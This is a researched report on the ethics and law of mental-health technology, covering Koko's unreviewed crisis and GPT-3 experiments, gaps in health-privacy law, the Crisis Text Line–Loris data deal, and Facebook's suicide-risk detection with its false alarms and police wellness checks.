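Koko's test began with software that searched posts on platforms including Facebook, Discord, Tumblr and Telegram for more than a thousand words and phrases, from "depression" to slang used to evade content filters. Users who posted one of these were directed to Koko's service, where they saw a privacy policy and terms of service explaining that Koko could use their data for research. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested a risk, the chatbot asked whether the problem was suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an eating disorder, abuse or something else. The software then assigned them to a group.

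People in the comparison group got the number of a crisis hotline, which is what most platforms offer. The others got the exercise, a short questionnaire interspersed with cat pictures. The questions covered why they were upset, what might help them cope and whom they could talk to. At the end, Koko showed them a safety plan based on their answers and asked them to save a screenshot. The same page also had hotline details.

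*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) found that, ten minutes later, the exercise group reported a greater fall in hopelessness, by about a third of a standard deviation. In that group, 78% said they had used the resources Koko gave them, compared with 39% of those who got only the hotline number.

These results are encouraging but limited. The confidence interval for hopelessness ran from 0.03 to 0.67 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. The published statistics imply that this comparison included about 155 people, well under half of the participants. The finding about resources is larger but harder to interpret, because the two groups had different resources to use. Someone in the exercise group could have looked at their safety plan and answered yes without contacting anyone. Ten minutes is also too short to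 show whether the exercise made people safer.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at Stony Brook University, and the fourth was Koko's founder, Rob Morris. Jessica Schleider, the psychologist who led the Stony Brook team, said the university's IRB office had formally determined that the team's part was "not human subjects research." She said that Koko's staff had designed the study, recruited the participants and collected the data, and that her lab had only analyzed de-identified results from an evaluation Koko had already planned.

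This reasoning fits federal policy. Under HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions*, a university is generally "engaged" in human subjects research if its staff interact with the subjects for the research, obtain their consent or receive identifiable private information about them. Receiving coded data without access to the key doesn't make a university engaged, and neither does writing the paper. The guidance doesn't list designing the study among the activities that do, so it probably mattered less that Koko designed the test than that Koko collected the data.

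Eric Perakslis, then chief science and digital officer at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, questioned whether the data were really anonymous. Koko had asked participants for personal details, including their age, gender identity and sexual identity, which he thought could be used to identify them. The legal test is whether the researcher can "readily" work out who someone is. A few demographic answers from users on several platforms probably wouldn't allow that, though a review board cautious about sensitive data might have asked for more protection.

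When HHS funds a study, these rules require at least one institution to be engaged in it, and therefore responsible for it. An institution that receives the grant directly is engaged even if another organization does all the work with the subjects. A privately funded study has no such guarantee. Stony Brook could correctly say that Koko had dealt with the participants, and the Common Rule did not apply to Koko unless a federal agency was supporting its part.

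### Earlier studies with the same division of labor

The best-known precedent is Facebook's emotion experiment. In 2012 the company altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect what they wrote. It worked with researchers at Cornell University, whose IRB did not review the experiment because Facebook had run it and collected the data. Meyer cites this as an example of how an academic can join a company's study without the university's ethics rules applying.

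Koko had also done this before, with Harvard. In August and September 2017 it randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of its service, using a tool it normally used to compare features such as color palettes. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes how software, with human moderators for the uncertain cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use one, and offered reluctant users short answers to common worries, such as the fear that a hotline would send the police.

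Several hours later, 49% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of the others. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and people at high risk were slightly less likely to answer. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis of "preexisting, anonymous data" but was not asked to approve the experiment that produced the data.

An IRB asked to approve the experiment itself would have had good reason to ask about users' ages. Koko didn't record them, but users in a separate survey that year averaged 18, with a wide spread, so the trial almost certainly included many minors. HHS has additional rules for research on children, which normally require a parent's permission. Asking for permission could have revealed the distress of a teenager who had told nobody at home. A board can waive the requirement in some cases, but nobody was required to consider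 the problem for this trial.

The 2017 trial was more careful than the 2022 one in one respect. The researchers showed people the crisis services first and did not offer the intervention to anyone who said they were very likely to use them, because they thought it would be unethical to get in the way. In 2022, the exercise group apparently saw the hotline details only at the end of the exercise. A delay of about a minute may well be harmless, particularly since only 22% of those asked in 2017 said they were very likely to use the services, but an IRB would have wanted a reason for it.

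Jaroszewski and colleagues raised some of these issues themselves. They asked how much users should be told about experiments on an app, and whether experiments in health apps should offer more benefit for a given risk than those in, say, financial apps, because health app users are more likely to be vulnerable. The collaboration with Stony Brook also produced *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022), which studied three courses on Tumblr, each lasting five to eight minutes, and looked for changes in hopelessness, self-hate and the desire to stop self-harm.

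### The GPT-3 trial

In October 2022, shortly after the crisis test, Koko tested AI-assisted advice on about 4,000 users. People on its service give each other advice, and for a few days they could have GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, draft their replies. They could edit the draft, send it unchanged or reject it. The trial produced about 30,000 AI-assisted messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Morris said recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. He ended the trial anyway because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile."

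Few people outside Koko noticed the trial until Morris described it on Twitter in January 2023. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people seeking help and told them afterwards. More than 1,200 people responded, most of them critically, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*.

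Morris said they had misread him, and that the "people" who lost interest were himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that each AI-assisted message carried a note that its author had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot." If so, the "hidden use" in the headline is wrong, and the trial was much less troubling than it first appeared. The person giving advice had chosen to use the AI, so the main concern is what the recipient knew. A recipient could learn from such a label that a bot was involved, but not that they were in an experiment, that the bot was a general-purpose language model nobody had tested for mental-health support, or that they could ask for a reply without it.

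There was also early confusion about the law. Morris argued that the trial was exempt from informed consent because Koko used no personal information and did not plan to publish a study, according to the AI Incident Database. Neither reason is quite right under the Common Rule. People can be human subjects without giving any personal information if a researcher interacts with them, and a decision not to publish doesn't by itself mean that a project isn't research. But if no federal agency was involved, the rule didn't apply, and Morris's conclusion was right. Gizmodo at first told readers that experimenting on people without informed consent is illegal, and had to correct it.

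John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, made a criticism that applies regardless of the labels' wording. He said that peer support can work very well when the people giving it are trained, but that Koko's users had no training and the service was largely untested before AI was added. He thought anyone departing from standard care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose" what they are doing.

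### Would asking for consent drive people away?

Critics were harsher about the crisis test. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it "completely, horribly unethical" to try unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Perakslis objected that the study did nothing to protect users from interactions that made them feel worse. He asked whether anyone had died afterwards and whether Koko had tried to find out. Morris said Koko had looked at effects beyond the ten-minute follow-up, but he gave no results.

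Morris's main defense was that the alternative was worse. Platforms typically show a hotline number and never find out whether it helps. He said that stopping people to ask separately for their consent would "churn out a ton of people" and keep them from getting help. He is probably right that some would leave, since people often abandon online forms and someone in acute distress has less patience than most. John Draper, a former director of the national suicide lifeline, was more sympathetic than Caplan. He was reassured that participants had felt more hopeful, but he also wanted services to keep checking on people who agreed to it.

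But the Common Rule already has a procedure for Morris's problem. An IRB can waive consent if a study involves minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm the participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must tell the participants about the study afterwards. Morris himself pointed out that boards often grant such exceptions for internet research. His argument supports asking a board for a waiver, but it doesn't justify going without a board. A board could also have considered something shorter than a full consent form, such as a single sentence explaining that Koko was comparing two kinds of help. The follow-up message ten minutes later could have explained the study and let people withdraw their answers.

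The terms of service are a weak substitute. Few people read such documents even when calm, and Koko presented its terms to people its software had just identified as being in crisis. Morris declined to say whether he thought the participants had meaningfully consented.

A better defense of Koko is Meyer's argument about corporate experiments generally, which she calls the "A/B illusion." People often object when a company randomly gives its users either A or B, even when they would have accepted it giving everyone A, or everyone B, without finding out which was better. Koko could have replaced the hotline number with its exercise for all users in August 2022. No research rule would have applied, because there would have been no research, and probably few people would have complained, but nobody would have known if the exercise had made people worse.

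This is a serious objection to having strict rules for experiments and none for product changes, which would encourage companies to change their products without measuring the effects. But it doesn't answer Perakslis's complaint, which was about what happened to participants who felt worse. An untested change to the whole service would have had the same fault on a larger scale. The argument supports reviewing risky changes to crisis services whether or not a company calls them experiments.

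### Ethics boards inside companies

Some companies have set up their own review. Facebook published a description of its internal process in 2016, two years after the outcry over the emotion experiment. Marks found that Facebook chose which projects its board reviewed. The people who wanted a project to go ahead, or their managers, could therefore decide that it needed no review, and the board might never hear of it. A university researcher, by contrast, has to submit any study the rules cover, even one the researcher thinks is harmless.

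University boards aren't fully independent either. Most of their members work for the institution whose research they review, and the institution benefits from grants and publications. But federal rules limit the institution's influence by requiring an outside member, excluding people with conflicts of interest and making a refusal final. A company can adopt the same safeguards, but no regulator will intervene if it leaves them out or abolishes the board after an inconvenient decision.

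Companies can hire an outside IRB. The genetic-testing company 23andMe has sent much of its research to one, including work with non-identifiable data that the Common Rule would not cover. As of 2016, Microsoft and the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit used outside boards for some projects and reviewed most of the rest internally. These examples suggest that technology businesses can operate with outside review. But the company still chooses the board, pays it and decides what to submit, so the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill unless lawmakers require research-style review of platforms, as some scholars propose.

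After the GPT-3 controversy, Morris said that Koko's clinical advisory board would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, including whether to seek IRB approval. He told Gizmodo that the question deserved wider discussion in the industry and that his company wanted to take part.

### How often do researchers discuss ethics at all?

Academic researchers usually have an IRB, but they write little about ethics in this field. Piers Gooding and Timothy Kariotis reviewed 132 empirical studies of algorithmic and data-driven technology in mental health in *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology in Mental Health Care* (2021). The largest group, 53 studies, used social media data. Only ten studies discussed ethics directly, and another ten indirectly. None dealt with legal issues in any depth, and almost none gave people who had used mental-health services a role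 in the work.

Some of the other researchers may have addressed ethics in their IRB applications, and computer science journals, where many of these studies appeared, leave little room for the subject. The review also covers work from before the current generation of chatbots, and it included only five studies of those newer systems. But readers of most of these papers could not tell what the researchers had done to protect people, or whether anyone had asked them to.

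Koko disclosed in its papers how it had obtained consent and what the university boards had and hadn't reviewed, which is how critics knew what to criticize. Companies that never publish don't face this scrutiny. Torous said that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished, so another company can repeat one on its own users without knowing it had already failed.

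## Who protects what people tell an app or a crisis service?

In its 2022 crisis test, Koko collected sensitive personal details from people in distress. HIPAA would have limited what a hospital could do with the same details from its patients, but Koko held them as consumer data, subject mainly to its own privacy policy and general consumer law.

The difference comes from HIPAA's original purpose. Congress passed the law in 1996 to help people keep their health insurance when they changed jobs and to standardize electronic billing. The privacy provisions came with the billing rules and bind the organizations that take part in that system, so a provider's duties can depend on how it sends its claims. Congress never passed a general law protecting health information no matter who holds it.

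HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) shows how easily information can lose HIPAA's protection. If a patient copies records from her doctor's website into an app she chose herself, HIPAA still covers the doctor's copy but not the app's. This is true even if the doctor recommended the app, the app sends reports back to the doctor, or the developer and the doctor linked their systems at the patient's request. HIPAA binds the developer only when a provider or health plan hires it, for example to counsel patients remotely. A developer that serves both a health plan and the public avoids HIPAA duties to its direct customers only as long as it keeps the two sets of data separate.

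### One sentence in three places

Suppose a man says "I've been thinking about suicide" to a hospital therapist, then types it into a wellness app and a general-purpose chatbot. Besides HIPAA, three laws could apply. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces, requires many health apps to tell users when someone obtains their information without permission. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is the best-known state law on health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

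| Law | Hospital therapist | Wellness app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Applies | Applies only if a provider or health plan hired the developer | Applies only if a provider or health plan hired the developer |
| FTC Act | Applies if the hospital operates for profit | Applies to a company | Applies to a company |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Does not apply | Probably applies | Unclear |
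| Washington's act | Exempts information that HIPAA protects | Applies if the user is in Washington | Probably applies if the user is in Washington |

Only the hospital has a duty of confidentiality in the ordinary sense. It can use the man's statement to treat him and bill for the treatment, but it needs his written authorization to sell the information or use it for most marketing. Among other exceptions, a therapist can disclose what he said if she believes this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Since 1996 federal courts have also recognized a privilege that generally keeps conversations with a licensed psychotherapist out of evidence, but it would not ordinarily cover a chat log.

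The uncertainty about chatbots comes from how the breach rule defines a personal health record, which must be able to draw information from more than one source. According to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*, the user doesn't have to turn this capability on. A mood tracker that can import sleep data from a watch therefore qualifies even if its user types in everything by hand. Many general-purpose chatbots can also draw on several sources, but it is an open question whether an ordinary chat history counts as a health record.

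### What chatbot users believe

Some people who use chatbots for support assume that hospital privacy rules cover what they type. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it.

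Seven of the 21 users thought HIPAA or similar health regulations covered their chats. One woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed ChatGPT's terms contained something equivalent. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies.

Thirteen of these people worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders, and ten took precautions. For example, a woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot to tell her story as if she were a character in a book. Others thought there was little to protect. One man worried about his credit card details but not about his chatbot conversations, although they covered worries about weight and self-image that he had kept from his wife. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people undervalue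 emotional disclosures compared with financial details or their location.

The sample was small and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the share among all users may not be a third. The interviews took place in August and September 2024, and people may have learned more since. But the misunderstanding matters even if it is less common, because a person who believes a chatbot is bound by the same rules as a therapist may tell it things they would otherwise leave out.

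### Health facts that nobody disclosed

A company can also learn about someone's health without being told. In *Emergent Medical Data*, Marks (2021) uses the title term for health information that AI infers from data with no obvious connection to health, such as purchases, locations or the wording of posts. His early example is the retailer Target, which in 2002 used statistics to identify pregnant customers from what they bought.

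In a University of Pennsylvania study that Marks describes, 999 patients let researchers link their Facebook posts, about 20 million words in all, to their medical records. Software looked for words more common among patients with each diagnosis. Religious words such as "god" and "pray" were associated with diabetes, and hostile language with substance use disorders. A company with a model like this can apply it to people who never shared a medical record and may not know the model exists.

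Correlations like these describe groups and can be wrong about individuals. Plenty of people who write "pray" don't have diabetes. Marks argued that there was little evidence that such profiling works. But a wrong inference can still do harm. An employer who wrongly concludes that an applicant has a drug problem may reject them.

HIPAA does little about companies that infer health information from shopping data because, as Marks points out, its drafters expected people to get health information by stealing or misusing medical records. European data protection law, by contrast, protects health data whatever its source.

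A chatbot company could in principle infer that a user is depressed from the hours when they log on or from changes in how they write, even if they have never mentioned it. Avoiding personal subjects therefore doesn't guarantee that a user's health stays private.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

The best-known dispute over this kind of data involved Crisis Text Line, a charity whose texters had told it about their crises directly. It stores conversations so that one counselor can take over from another and texters can return later. It also uses them to train counselors and improve the software that ranks incoming texts by risk. From 2016, academic researchers could apply to study conversations with the identifying details removed, if an institutional review board had approved the study. The charity told researchers that it would "never ever ever" share the data for commercial use.

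The promise disappeared from the charity's website by late July 2017, according to Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer counselor, reconstructed what followed from public records and archived web pages. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on November 16, 2017. On January 10, 2018, it received a license to use the charity's de-identified transcripts, which it planned to use to build customer service software. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organizations.

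The technology researcher danah boyd, one of the directors who approved the plan, explained why in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The charity needed money, and its income in 2017 was only $2.6 million, according to Mashable. The board had refused to sell data outright and disliked the idea of billing insurers, but volunteers kept saying that their crisis training helped them at work, and companies might pay for similar training. Crisis Text Line took a significant share in Loris and the right to a board seat. Boyd voted for the plan because she hoped that teaching more people these skills would reduce the need for a crisis line.

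The charity's legal basis for sharing the conversations was its terms of service, which gave it broad control over the data. Texters received a link to the terms at the start of each conversation. Boyd did not consider this meaningful consent: "I knew darn straight that no one would read it." She had been willing to use texters' data without their explicit consent when it helped other people in crisis, but found sharing it with Loris a harder decision.

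The arrangement was never secret, but few people noticed it until Politico published a story on January 28, 2022. The charity at first defended itself by citing a 2019 journal article about its research program and a letter in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called it a "model steward of personal data." EPIC (2022) replied that its letter concerned academic research and that nobody had told it about Loris. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, demanded that the sharing stop and called for an FTC investigation.

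On January 31, three days after the story, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) also announced a plain summary at the top of the terms and said that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. Boyd wrote that she would not have voted for the plan if she had known what she later learned.

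Dena Trujillo, the charity's later chief executive, gave its fullest defense in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025). She wrote that the charity had never made money from personally identifiable information, had gained nothing financially from Loris, and had hoped its methods could reduce stress in other settings. She also correctly noted that Loris was founded after the pilot program for academic research had ended. But the article about that program, published in January 2019, did not mention Loris, although Reierson's dates show that the license was a year old by then.

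The charity's data ethics committee, made up of outside academics, reviewed researchers' proposals. Eysenbach (2025) praises the committee as a model in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, but notes that it was apparently not consulted about Loris. Facebook's internal ethics board had the same weakness. According to Trujillo, an IRB has also overseen the charity's in-house research since 2023.

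HIPAA probably wouldn't have prevented this. A crisis line that never bills insurers is unlikely to be a covered provider. Even a hospital can share records without its patients' permission once it has de-identified them, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing names from a long conversation about someone's life is harder than removing them from a table of test results, and boyd acknowledged that someone might still be able to identify texters from the scrubbed data. EPIC thought that no amount of scrubbing could justify making money from such conversations, a principle that none of the privacy laws in the table contains.

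### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Carr's request for an investigation also faced a limit on the FTC's authority. The FTC Act generally covers businesses that operate for profit, so the agency mostly can't act against genuine charities. It had authority over Loris, but Crisis Text Line had made the promise about commercial use. The breach rule does cover nonprofits, but it excludes information that meets HIPAA's standard for de-identification, as JD Supra notes.

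The FTC has more power over companies that break promises about identifiable data. In March 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counseling service, of giving customers' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questions to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. Because the email addresses came from a counseling service, Facebook could infer that their owners had probably looked for therapy. According to EPIC (2023), the complaint relied heavily on the intake questionnaire, in which BetterHelp had repeatedly promised to keep health information private.

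BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on the accusations. The Federal Trade Commission made its order final in July 2023. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million, which went to customers, and can no longer share health data for advertising. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC to BetterHelp* (2023), it must also get customers' express consent before giving personal information to certain third parties for any purpose, tell the companies that received the data to delete it, limit how long it keeps data, and run a comprehensive privacy program.

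In April 2024 Cerebral, a telehealth company that offers mental health treatment, agreed to a harsher order, subject to a court's approval. The Federal Trade Commission had accused it of disclosing sensitive health information to third parties for advertising, failing to secure patients' data and making subscriptions hard to cancel. Healthcare Dive reported that Cerebral would pay nearly $5.1 million in partial refunds and a $10 million civil penalty, of which the FTC would suspend all but $2 million because the company couldn't afford the rest. Cerebral would also need an outside security assessment every two years.

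The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. Cerebral faced a penalty because the FTC could also use two narrower laws, which Inside Privacy identifies as one on fraud in addiction treatment and one on online subscriptions. A chatbot company that offers no addiction treatment and lets subscribers cancel easily would not face either penalty for the same misuse of data.

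The Health Breach Notification Rule partly fills that gap because violations carry civil penalties. The amended version took effect on July 29, 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). It makes clear that a "breach" includes a company's own unauthorized disclosures as well as hacking. An app that secretly sends users' health information to an advertiser must therefore notify the users, the FTC and sometimes the media, which few companies would want to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) argues that the FTC has essentially turned a notification rule into a privacy rule.

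The rule is still weaker than a duty of confidentiality. A company can share the information if its users authorize it, and the rule does much less to limit the company's own use of it, such as training a model or choosing which advertisements to show. The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots, opened in September 2025, includes questions about how companies use conversations but doesn't change the companies' duties.

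The FTC Act has a similar weakness. A company that clearly discloses what it does with conversations may not have deceived anyone, even if hardly anyone reads the disclosure. The FTC can also call a practice unfair when the company has broken no promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It usually makes that case against one company at a time, after people have already handed over their information, whereas a therapist owes confidentiality from the first session without having to promise it.

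An FTC order can create something like that duty for the company that signs it. The advertising ban in Cerebral's order has no exception for customers who consent, which Arnold & Porter (2024) calls "an extraordinary measure." On this point Cerebral's customers would have more protection than hospital patients, because HIPAA lets a hospital use patients' information for marketing if they authorize it. Cerebral's competitors face no such ban unless the FTC brings a case against them too.

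### State laws that apply in advance

Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closer to imposing a duty before anything goes wrong. A company needs a person's consent to collect health data beyond what it needs to provide the service they asked for, separate consent to share it beyond that purpose, and a signed authorization to sell it. People can also have their data deleted. The Act's definition of health data includes information that a company infers from non-health data with algorithms or machine learning, and uses Marks's word "emergent." The Act would therefore cover a store that used purchase records to work out which customers were depressed, even if the store ran no health app and held no medical records.

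Nevada has a similar law, which only its attorney general can enforce. California has used its general privacy law instead. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website, partly over sharing with advertisers the titles of articles people had read. Some of the titles suggested that the reader had recently received a diagnosis. The case comes close to Marks's idea because reading an article discloses nothing to a doctor, though these titles were much more obviously connected to illness than prayer is to diabetes.

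Washington's act also has gaps. It excludes de-identified data, so a deal like the one with Loris could still be lawful there. A chatbot company can collect whatever it needs to answer a user, which includes nearly everything the user types, and users may read another consent screen no more closely than they read the terms of service. Unlike the FTC Act, Washington's act lets individuals sue, but only under the state's consumer protection law, which requires an injury to "business or property." If a company carelessly shared a man's messages about suicide and they reached his family, he could not recover damages under that law for distress alone.

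## How do platforms detect suicide risk, and what can go wrong?

A therapist may break confidentiality if she believes a patient is in serious and imminent danger. Social media companies make similar disclosures about people their staff have never met, after software has searched a very large number of posts. The best-documented example is Facebook's system, which can lead to police visiting a user's home.

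### Facebook's system in 2017 and 2018

Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts in 2017. Until then it had relied on users to report them, but users reported some too late and many not at all, according to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018). In September 2021 the company, which became Meta a month later, warned that its published descriptions of the system might be out of date, so the account here is historical.

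Facebook's engineers first searched for keywords that experts associated with suicide, but this flagged too many people who were joking about homework. They then trained a machine learning model on posts that friends and family had reported, using the decisions of Facebook's reviewers as the correct answers. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the most useful examples were posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. These were full of the kinds of jokes and exaggerations that the keyword search had wrongly flagged, so the model could learn to distinguish them from real distress.

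The model worked in stages. One program split each post into short pieces of text and gave high weights to those that appeared much more often in worrying posts than in harmless ones. A second program did the same for the comments, which were valuable evidence because friends often know more than the post reveals. For example, "Tell me where you are" suggested an emergency, while "Call anytime" suggested something less urgent.

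Facebook fed both scores into a random forest, a model that runs each case through many decision trees and combines their results. The model also used the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post was on the user's own page or a friend's. The engineers later added neural networks, which are better at recognizing different wordings of the same idea. Text accounted for about 80% of the total importance of the inputs in their best model.

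If a post scored high enough, it went to a human reviewer, who handled it like a post reported by a friend. The reviewer could choose to show the person helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, a specialized team decided whether to ask local police or other first responders to make a wellness check. Facebook told Marks that this team included people who had worked in law enforcement and on suicide hotlines, but did not tell him what criteria they used.

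### What the model learned

According to Marks, a basic weakness of this method is that Facebook had no medical records and so could not train its model on actual suicides or suicide attempts. It used the judgments of worried users and its own moderators instead, so the system may predict what those people perceive as suicide risk. People whose friends never notice their distress would rarely appear in the training examples, although the software might be most useful for them.

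Facebook's early claims about accuracy have the same problem. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) quotes an interview in which Vanessa Callison-Burch, a product manager, said the AI was "actually more accurate" than users' reports. Without data on what happened to people afterwards, the company could presumably check that claim only against its reviewers' opinions.

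Wellness checks could have supplied some of that data. Facebook worked with first responders on more than 100 checks in about a month, according to its *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), and the reported total reached 3,500 by late 2018. But a Facebook spokeswoman, Emily Cain, told Marks that "most of the time we do not know the outcome," because first responders usually keep it confidential. They occasionally told Facebook the outcome, but Marks could not establish whether the company used this information to improve the model.

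Facebook executive Antigone Davis also defended keeping some details secret, arguing that releasing too much could let people "play games with the system" (MPR News, *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018). That is a reasonable argument for hiding the exact threshold that triggers a review, but not for hiding the system's error rate, which nobody could use to fool it. Facebook's engineers had already published many of the signals the model used.

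### What Meta does now

Meta still describes much the same process, which covers posts and live videos on Facebook and Instagram. It uses the technology in "many countries," although Facebook left the European Union out of its 2017 expansion. Meta's public description does not include an error rate, the current training data or the results of wellness checks.

Meta's most recent annual figure is 19,000 emergency referrals, far more than the 3,500 checks reported in 2018, but the two numbers may not be comparable. Some of the earlier counts covered only cases that software had found, while the recent one covers posts that Meta learned about in any way. Neither number measures how many people were in danger.

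No health regulator or independent ethics committee had to approve Facebook's system. In 2021, Facebook updated its technical descriptions to add that the algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition. The FDA defines medical devices partly by their intended use, so this wording helps keep the software outside that definition.

Meta says that wellness checks have saved lives, and with so many referrals, some probably have. But in *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a review of 28 articles, Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues (2022) found few quantitative studies of any kind and concluded that researchers would need large, well-designed studies to find out whether such algorithms reduce suicide rates. An estimate of the system's effect would also have to subtract any harm to people who were never in danger, and there are probably many of them.

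### Why most alarms are false

Even accurate software will mostly flag people who aren't in danger if the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 200 are in imminent danger of suicide. Its software flags 80% of the people in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). All the numbers in this example are invented.

The software flags 160 of the 200 people in danger and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,800 people who are not in danger, or 9,998 people. Only 160 of the 10,158 flags are correct, or about 1.6%. If the specificity rises to 99.9%, meaning the software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the people who are not in danger, there are about 1,000 false alarms and about 14% of the flags are correct.

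Human review can improve this further. Suppose the platform keeps the first version of the software and its reviewers recognize 90% of the flagged people who are in danger and dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

| Invented system | People in danger flagged | People in danger missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with 99% specificity | 160 | 40 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
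| Software with 99.9% specificity | 160 | 40 | About 1,000 | 14% |
| Software with 99% specificity, then human review | 144 | 56 | About 500 | 22% |

Although the reviewers in this example are very good, more than three-quarters of the people they escalate are not in danger. They also dismiss 16 people who are in danger. The platform could miss fewer cases by lowering its threshold, but this would raise more false alarms.

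Real reviewers have a harder task than the example suggests, because they can usually see only suicidal thoughts in a post, and most people with such thoughts never act on them. Marks cites US government estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Even if a platform detected serious suicidal thoughts perfectly, its reviewers would still not know which of those people would attempt suicide.

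Hospitals also struggle with false alarms, despite having better data. A 2017 study that Marks describes used the records of 5,167 adults treated at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For predictions made seven days before a first suicide attempt, its model would rank a patient who made an attempt as riskier than one who did not about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is much better than traditional questionnaires, which often do little better than chance, but such a model can still produce mostly false alarms when attempts are rare.

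Whether a 1.6% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the other 98.4%. Greg Simon, a researcher who has built prediction models from patient records, compared false alarms to those from a car's blind-spot warning, which barely inconvenience the driver. Marks accepted the comparison for mild responses, such as information about a counseling center, but rejected it for most others. The veterans' program REACH VET can tolerate many false alarms because a coordinator responds by offering support. A platform that asks the police to visit needs far more certainty, but a reviewer reading a post has far less information than a coordinator with a patient's medical records.

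### Police at the door

Alicia Raimundo, a Canadian visiting New York, found police at her hotel room door because she had posted song lyrics on Facebook. They told her they believed she was at risk of suicide and stayed for two hours. She had attempted suicide years earlier but was not struggling that day, according to The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017). An acquaintance, not an algorithm, had flagged the post, but an algorithm trained on such reports could easily make the same mistake.

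In an Ohio case that Marks describes, Facebook warned the police that a woman might be suicidal. Marks does not mention whether software or another user first drew Facebook's attention to her. She told the officers that she was not having suicidal thoughts, and they replied that they would take her to a hospital against her will if she refused to go. The case shows how little a person's denial may count after a company has alerted the police. An officer who leaves risks being blamed for a death, and people who are suicidal sometimes deny it.

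Police responses to reports of suicide risk can also be violent. In January 2018 an officer in Kansas shot and killed John Albers, a high school student, as he backed his family's minivan out of the garage. A 911 caller had reported that Albers was threatening suicide on a video call. That May, people who had seen worrying tweets by the former Army analyst Chelsea Manning called the police. Security video showed four officers entering her apartment, three with guns drawn and one with a Taser.

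People, not software, raised the alarm in both cases and in two earlier police killings that Marks recounts. His evidence shows that wellness checks can be deadly, but it does not include a death that began with an automated alert. It is still reasonable to fear such a death, because the same officers respond to platform referrals and 911 calls, and thousands more referrals mean thousands more encounters. Data on how these checks end would show how often such deaths happen, but Facebook rarely received it.

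US police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they may enter without one if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent physical harm. Marks also argued that an unexplained alert from a company with no published accuracy figures may not be a reasonable basis for that belief. In some countries, a police visit could have led to the person being prosecuted for attempting suicide. Marks listed Singapore and Malaysia among these countries in 2019, though both have since repealed the offense.

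### Hospital treatment, stigma and silence

Involuntary hospital treatment can keep a suicidal person alive through a crisis. But someone who did not need it loses their freedom, may be medicated against their will, and has a record of suicidal thoughts in their medical file. Marks warned that unnecessary confinement could also increase the risk of suicide, because the risk is high shortly after people enter or leave a hospital.

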